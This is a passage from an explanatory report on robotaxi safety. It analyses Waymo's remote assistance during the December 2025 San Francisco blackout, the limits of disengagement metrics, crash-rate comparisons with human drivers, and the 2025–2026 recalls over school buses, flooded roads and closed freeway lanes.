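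The danger can also keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A crash a second or two after a takeover may therefore still be partly due to the automation. Drivers tend to intervene when a situation is already getting worse, so these results don't show that taking over caused the danger.

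### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's remote assistants don't drive its cars. A car sends a question, and an assistant replies with advice that the software can use or reject. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and remote assistance failed across a large part of the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases it also asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this timeline:

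| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some signals are already out, but the cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, replies slow down and some cars stay at dark intersections |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

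Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, almost certainly counted stops instead of cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases. Waymo said some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

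According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March 2026 that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

The cars nevertheless crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem did not appear to be a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". This is a persuasive explanation of the traffic jams. But Waymo did not say how many of the crossings followed a confirmation from staff, so the total is not evidence of how well the cars would have managed alone.

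Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as having lost power, so that cars there request confirmation less often. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager as saying that cars notified of a regional outage don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights.

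### Why staffing for ordinary days fails

An invented fleet shows how quickly a shared cause can overwhelm remote staff. It has 1,200 cars, and each sends one request per hour of driving, which makes 20 requests a minute. Each request takes an assistant half a minute. The average number of busy assistants is

requests per minute × minutes per request = 20 × 0.5 = 10

If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about √10, or roughly 3. The company employs 20 assistants, so only about one request in 270 has to wait. A larger fleet needs fewer assistants per car because independent requests partly even out. A fleet four times as large would need about 60 assistants for similar service, rather than 80.

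Then the power fails in an area with 300 of the 1,200 cars. Each of these cars reaches a dark signal after three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. They send 100 requests a minute and the other 900 cars send 15, but 20 assistants can answer only 40. The backlog at first grows by 75 requests a minute. It eventually levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests. If assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, the time T from request to answer, in minutes, settles where

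300 / (3 + T) + 900 / (60 + T) = 40

which gives T ≈ 8.2. Each car in the blackout then drives for three minutes and stands still for eight, so about 220 of the 300 are blocking intersections at any moment. About 110 cars in the rest of the city are also waiting, although their traffic lights work.

The company would need about 80 assistants, four times its normal staff, to answer promptly in these conditions. Reducing the number of requests would be much cheaper. If the cars requested help at only one dark signal in ten, there would be 25 requests a minute, and the original 20 assistants could answer nearly all of them immediately. The company would then need evidence that the cars can safely cross the other nine in ten without help.

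A real surge can be worse than calculated here. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxi companies often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when staff are overloaded, which could make delays escalate. In pictures of the blackout, he also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. If car A is stuck behind car B, answering A first achieves nothing, but a system that treats each car separately can't detect this.

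Smith also questions how to classify a car that waits in traffic for help. At level 4 on the SAE scale of automation, a vehicle must reach a safe state by itself, while at level 3 it can rely on a person to take over. He says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. This test is sensible because it depends on what the car does when nobody responds to its request for help.

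### What companies disclosed in 2026

In January 2026 Waymo refused to tell the California regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. In February, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven, including Aurora (2026), replied by letter but refused to say how often staff help their vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, summarises the answers.

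Waymo disclosed the most about its staffing. *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that provide more than 400,000 rides a week. Waymo's letter adds that about half of these assistants are in the Philippines, and that the cars resolve most of their own requests before an assistant answers.

These numbers limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 106 seconds per ride, so they can't be supervising each car continuously. But an answer typically takes only seconds, so staff could be giving several answers per ride or almost none.

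Other companies described different arrangements. Tesla's letter says that staff can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or moving at up to 2 mph, and drive it at up to 10 mph. Aurora's assistants can only give advice to its trucks, which are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody replies. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Doing this early enough can prevent some of the backlog in the invented fleet, though cars already on the road still have to handle any delay in getting help.

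Markey's office criticised the signal delay between cars and remote staff, which for Waymo is typically 150 milliseconds when the staff are in the US and 250 when they are abroad. Such a delay matters for remote driving, but much less for advice to a stationary car, which can wait minutes for a free assistant.

The companies also said their software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office points to an NTSB finding that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. This shows that the software doesn't always catch an assistant's mistake, though one case can't show how often that happens. *What happened when a heavily tested robotaxi fleet met new situations?* covers the school bus incidents.

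### What a system never has to represent

If a car always hands a certain situation to a person, its engineers don't have to model that situation. Suppose a car stops and asks for help whenever a police officer is directing traffic. A remote assistant watches the video and replies "go" or "wait". The software has to recognise a police officer, but it doesn't have to interpret a raised palm or a beckoning hand. The car could have a perfect record in these situations for years because the assistants understand the gestures.

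The blackout revealed such a gap. A person who has passed five dark signals realises the power is out and expects the sixth to be dark too. Waymo's fix gives its cars that regional context. Before the fix, the cars relied more on people to judge individual intersections, and in small outages there were enough people to do it.

Outsiders therefore measure the combined performance of the person and the machine. Suppose every dangerous error by a car causes a crash unless its supervisor corrects it. The table shows two hypothetical cars.

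| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per million miles | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor misses | 0.1% | 10% |
| Crashes per million miles with the supervisor | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes per million miles without the supervisor | 1,000 | 10 |

The two cars have the same supervised crash rate, but without supervisors Car 1 would be a hundred times as dangerous as Car 2. Bainbridge's argument also implies that the first two rows are linked, because a supervisor gets less practice and pays less attention as the car improves. The supervised crash rate may therefore fall much less than the car's own error rate.

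### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. For years California required companies testing autonomous cars to report their disengagements, and people compared the companies by miles per disengagement. This measure would distinguish Car 1, whose supervisor would intervene 999 times per million miles, from Car 2, whose supervisor would intervene only nine times. But the number of disengagements equals the number of errors by the car only if supervisors intervene every time the car is about to make a dangerous error and never otherwise.

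Real takeovers in Wang and Zhou's data are far from this ideal. They removed cases in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light that the system could not handle, as well as cases with an unclear context, which left only 6,206 of the 16,446 takeovers (38%). Even these include takeovers by drivers who were merely uncomfortable with what the car was doing.

The supervisor's temperament also affects the number of disengagements. Suppose a car makes five dangerous errors in 1,000 miles. A cautious driver catches all five and takes over another 15 times unnecessarily, which makes 20 disengagements and no crashes. A relaxed driver catches four, misses one that causes a crash, and never takes over unnecessarily. The same car now averages 250 miles per disengagement instead of 50. A company can therefore improve its figure without changing the software by telling its safety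 drivers to intervene less.

Disengagement counts can leave out remote assistance. A driverless car that stops and sends a query to a remote operator stays in automated mode, so a company can report no disengagements while people still resolve the car's hardest cases.

Counting requests instead has its own problems. Waymo calls the raw number "not material" in its letter, partly because the cars often settle the question themselves. May Mobility writes in its letter that companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. In its filing on the blackout, Waymo added that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed help. These problems are good reasons to publish requests by type and outcome, rather than to publish nothing. Without any figures, outsiders can't tell whether a fleet's dependence on people is falling.

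### Corrections as training data

Supervisors' corrections can also serve as training data that reduces the need for later supervision. They come from situations that are hard for the system, which are scarce in ordinary recordings. DAgger, described earlier, uses such corrections to train a policy in the states it reaches by itself, and a supervised fleet collects similar data every day.

Motional, the best example among the seven companies, says in its letter that paths reviewed by its remote staff can become training data. The share of its remote interactions that involved unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, which the company attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. If the number of other requests per mile stayed the same, requests per mile about stationary obstacles fell by more than 99%. But the letter gives only shares, so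 part of the change could come from growth in other kinds of request.

Drivers' corrections can also help engineers judge the automated driving that came before them. Wang and Zhou fitted a simple model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. They then applied it to the automated driving before takeovers. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car closed on the vehicle ahead more threateningly than the model predicted a human would. Engineers could use this comparison to find cases where the way the car closed on another vehicle felt wrong to drivers, including some where nobody intervened.

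Data from human interventions leave out the mistakes that supervisors don't notice and the extreme situations that good supervisors prevent by intervening early. If people always correct a car when it is half a metre off course, the data will contain no examples of it recovering from two metres off, where it might end up once nobody is on board.

### Learning when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks is dangerous. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a method that lets a robot with a language-model planner decide when to ask. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The method has these steps:

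1. The language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a score.
2. Conformal prediction, described earlier, sets a threshold from examples with known correct answers, and the robot keeps every action that scores above it.
3. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If more remain, it asks the person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.2 and scores of 0.6 for the plastic bowl and 0.3 for the metal one, both stay in the set, so the robot asks a person. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.05, it would go ahead with the plastic bowl. The method guarantees a chosen rate of task success if people answer correctly and the new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples.

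The method works well for an ambiguous instruction, where the model rates several familiar actions as plausible. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may give a high score to a single wrong action, so the robot doesn't ask. Michelle Zhao and colleagues addressed part of this in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024). Their robot adjusts its threshold during use, based on feedback from a person, and asks more often when the person's behaviour no longer matches its predictions. It still needs some feedback before it can adjust.

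Even if cars judged better when to ask for help, a blackout could still cause a surge of requests, because every car could be right to be uncertain at the same time. A fleet therefore also needs a rule for what each car does while it waits, such as clearing the intersection first.

### Separating the machine from its supervisor

The most useful evidence would be a record of what the machine would have done without the person. For remote assistance, this is often easy to collect. Motional's cars, for example, already send a proposed plan with each request, and the assistant approves it or suggests another. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 requests and finds that the assistant agreed with the car in 970. In the other 30, the reviewers judge that the assistant was right 20 times and the car 10 times, so the assistants prevented 20 mistakes and suggested 10. The cars' own plans were also better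 than the number of requests alone would indicate.

Reviewers would also have to check a random sample of moments when the car did not request help. Otherwise a car could score well because nobody reviewed the mistakes it made with high confidence. To measure the assistants separately, the company could mix in recorded requests with known answers and count the assistants' errors.

After a driver takes over, engineers can replay the situation in a simulator without the intervention to see whether the car would have crashed. The result depends on how realistically the simulator models other road users, so it is weaker evidence than a log of what the car planned to do. But it can help distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those made for other reasons, such as turning into a petrol station.

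None of these checks covers a day when hundreds of cars need help at once. To test that, a company could simulate a whole district, turn off the traffic lights and delay every answer from the human supervisors by ten minutes. It could then publish how many cars kept driving safely, how many pulled out of traffic and how many blocked a lane.

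## What happened when a heavily tested robotaxi fleet met new situations?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer serious crashes than average human drivers would have had over that distance. But between September 2025 and November 2026, they drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. The failures at school buses and closed lanes continued after Waymo updated its software to prevent them.

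### The crash record

Waymo compares its cars with a benchmark for average human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The benchmark comes from police crash reports and estimates of how far passenger vehicles drove on the same types of road. Waymo weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

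| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with an exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare, independent events. For three crashes, the interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is exact, the true reduction is between about 85% and 99%, so luck can't explain the result. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

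The choice of benchmark affects the results more than chance does. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark for serious crashes has no such correction, so it may slightly understate Waymo's advantage. However, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The UN rules require performance at least as good as a competent driver's, which is a higher standard.

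An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, supports the main result. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample there was small.

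*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind these figures, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This fits Waymo's own breakdown, in which 88 of 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Many of the injuries that still occur probably come from other drivers running into Waymo's cars.

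Critics have objected mainly to the limits of the data. Analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, notes that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo because other companies' mileage was not available. According to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless fleets.

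Waymo's record can't yet show whether its cars are less deadly than human drivers. The fleet has almost reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo's headline measure combines deaths with serious injuries, and the miles span many versions of the software.

### Stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 17 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

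Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, dated 10 December 2025. Its cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to clear the road. The feature caused this behaviour only after another part of the software changed, which is a good example of the interactions between parts that Nancy Leveson warns about.

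The first known case was on 22 September 2025, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. By mid-November the company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district reported another violation on 1 December and said that Waymo had refused its request to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

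On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing's statement that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency kept the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

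The fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the fix had been in place for almost a year when the query opened. If the count covers that whole period, which included about nine months of school, most incidents would fall after the fix even if the monthly rate had dropped by three quarters. The later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the assistant's wrong answer in January.

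### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Transport Topics reports that this happened in San Antonio, where Waymo then temporarily suspended its service.

As in the Cruise crash, a better out-of-distribution detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the problem. In Waymo's simulator, a flood would reveal this fault only if testers placed it on a fast road and checked that the car stopped instead of just slowing down.

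Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles and said it was still developing a final remedy. NHTSA accepted the notice but marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

### Closed freeway lanes and police directions

Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding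 other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the July version of the report, also published by NHTSA, new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car in a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless vehicles had the update.

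The failures recurred in the autumn. The new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its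 self-driving cars*).

About a week later Waymo filed two more recalls, which together appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Waymo had already updated the software when it filed. On 30 November the cars were still off the freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says that California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

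### How both records can be true

Most of these failures could not have affected the crash comparison. The school bus incidents in the December recall and the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused no collisions, so they do not add to the crash count. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and San Antonio is not among the five areas compared.

Even a failure that causes crashes can have little effect on an average. Suppose a situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, and the cars mishandle it half the time while human drivers mishandle it 1% of the time. In 271 million miles, the cars would meet it about 2,700 times and mishandle it about 1,350 times. If one mistake in 1,000 led to a serious injury, this would add between one and two serious crashes to Waymo's three. The overall reduction would fall from 95% to about 92%, even though the cars would mishandle that situation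 50 times as often as human drivers.

To judge a particular kind of failure, outsiders need to know how often the cars met the situation. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days is about one every 2 million miles. The cars would have failed at one closure in ten if they passed 110 in that time, but at only one in 1,000 if they passed 11,000. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

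The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each incursion had a 24% chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 incursions. A 24% risk would be unacceptable, since some of these lanes had workers on foot.

The incidents also came in clusters. Of the 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones that the recall documents list for 2026, 15 happened on three days. Waymo's cars run the same software, so several can make the same mistake at the same place, whereas one human driver may correctly read a row of cones that another misread. The Poisson intervals assume independent events, so they would be too narrow if serious crashes also clustered.

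### Repairing the software or narrowing the domain

Waymo has changed its software so that its cars handle such situations better, and has narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) so that they are less likely to meet them. The table shows which remedy it used in each case.

| Situation | Change to the software | Change to the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Staying stopped takes priority over clearing the way | None; Waymo declined the district's request |
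| Flooded roads | In development when Waymo filed the recall | No fast roads when and where flooding is likely |
| Construction zones, June | Better recognition, higher priority, lower speed | Temporary freeway restrictions |
| Closed lanes, November | In development | No freeways |
| Police hand signals | Update installed before the recall | None reported |

Narrowing the operational design domain is much faster than updating the software. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the same day as the incident, whereas eight weeks passed between the first known school bus case and the end of the software update. A restriction is also easier to verify. An engineer can check on a map that no route uses a freeway, but can't check every arrangement of cones that a car might misread.

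A narrower ODD protects people only if the car can detect the boundary. Freeways are easy to exclude, but excluding flooded roads depends on weather forecasts and maps of where water collects, so a blocked drain could flood a road that Waymo still considers safe. Restricting where the car drives also doesn't improve its software, which may still mishandle deep water or closed lanes, and ordinary streets have roadworks too. Keeping cars off freeways also sends passengers along surface streets, which have more pedestrians and junctions, so total risk may fall by less than the freeway risk.

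In Austin, temporarily narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) would have been reasonable. Suspending service near schools for a few hours a day would have lost Waymo some rides, but it would have prevented most of the violations while engineers tested the fix. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. If human drivers do so more often than Waymo's cars, replacing a Waymo ride with a human-driven one could make children less safe. Waymo has not published the comparison, so outsiders can't judge how strong this argument is.

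### Do the repairs last?

Waymo called the November recalls standard steps in its approach to safety and said they would "strengthen how the Waymo Driver navigates closed freeway lanes", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. In June, the company had described the construction-zone problem as "an area of improvement", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

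Parts of the record support this account. Waymo found the first school bus case itself, and in the spring it restricted freeway driving within a day of the Bay Area incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles whose software could make them hit roadway barriers. That recall applied only to software versions older than the November 2024 release. The overall crash record has also stayed good as the fleet has grown. Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction in serious crashes over 220 million miles in its previous update, and the figure is now 95%.

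Waymo's response in the autumn is harder to defend, because it stopped freeway trips nationally only after eleven incidents, when California had already acted. In the spring it had restricted freeway driving after six incidents and again after seven. If Waymo had set a threshold before its cars returned to freeways in June, such as two entries into closed lanes in a month, it might have stopped freeway trips weeks earlier.

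The record is mixed on whether engineers can make a fleet safe by fixing one failure at a time. Repairs probably work well for common situations, because these provide many examples to train on and many chances to notice that a repair has failed. This may partly explain why Waymo has so few serious crashes. The evidence is less encouraging for rarer situations. A software update caused the school bus fault, so a repair can create a new failure. Cars were also entering closed lanes again about three months after the construction-zone remedy.

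The June repair may have worked on the closures it was designed for despite those later entries, because "closed lane" covers planned roadworks with signs, a row of cones after a crash and a police car parked across the road. If each type needs its own repair, Waymo faces the long tail of rare causes described earlier, but the problem is much smaller if one better model of where cars may drive would handle them all. To find out, engineers could leave some types of closure out of the repair work and test the updated software on them.

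California will need evidence of this sort before it lifts the restriction. If the DMV wanted to be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than one closed lane in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, so the company can apparently still collect real encounters with a safety driver on board. Passing the same row of cones 3,000 times would not be enough, because the June update may already have handled the closures Waymo's engineers had seen.
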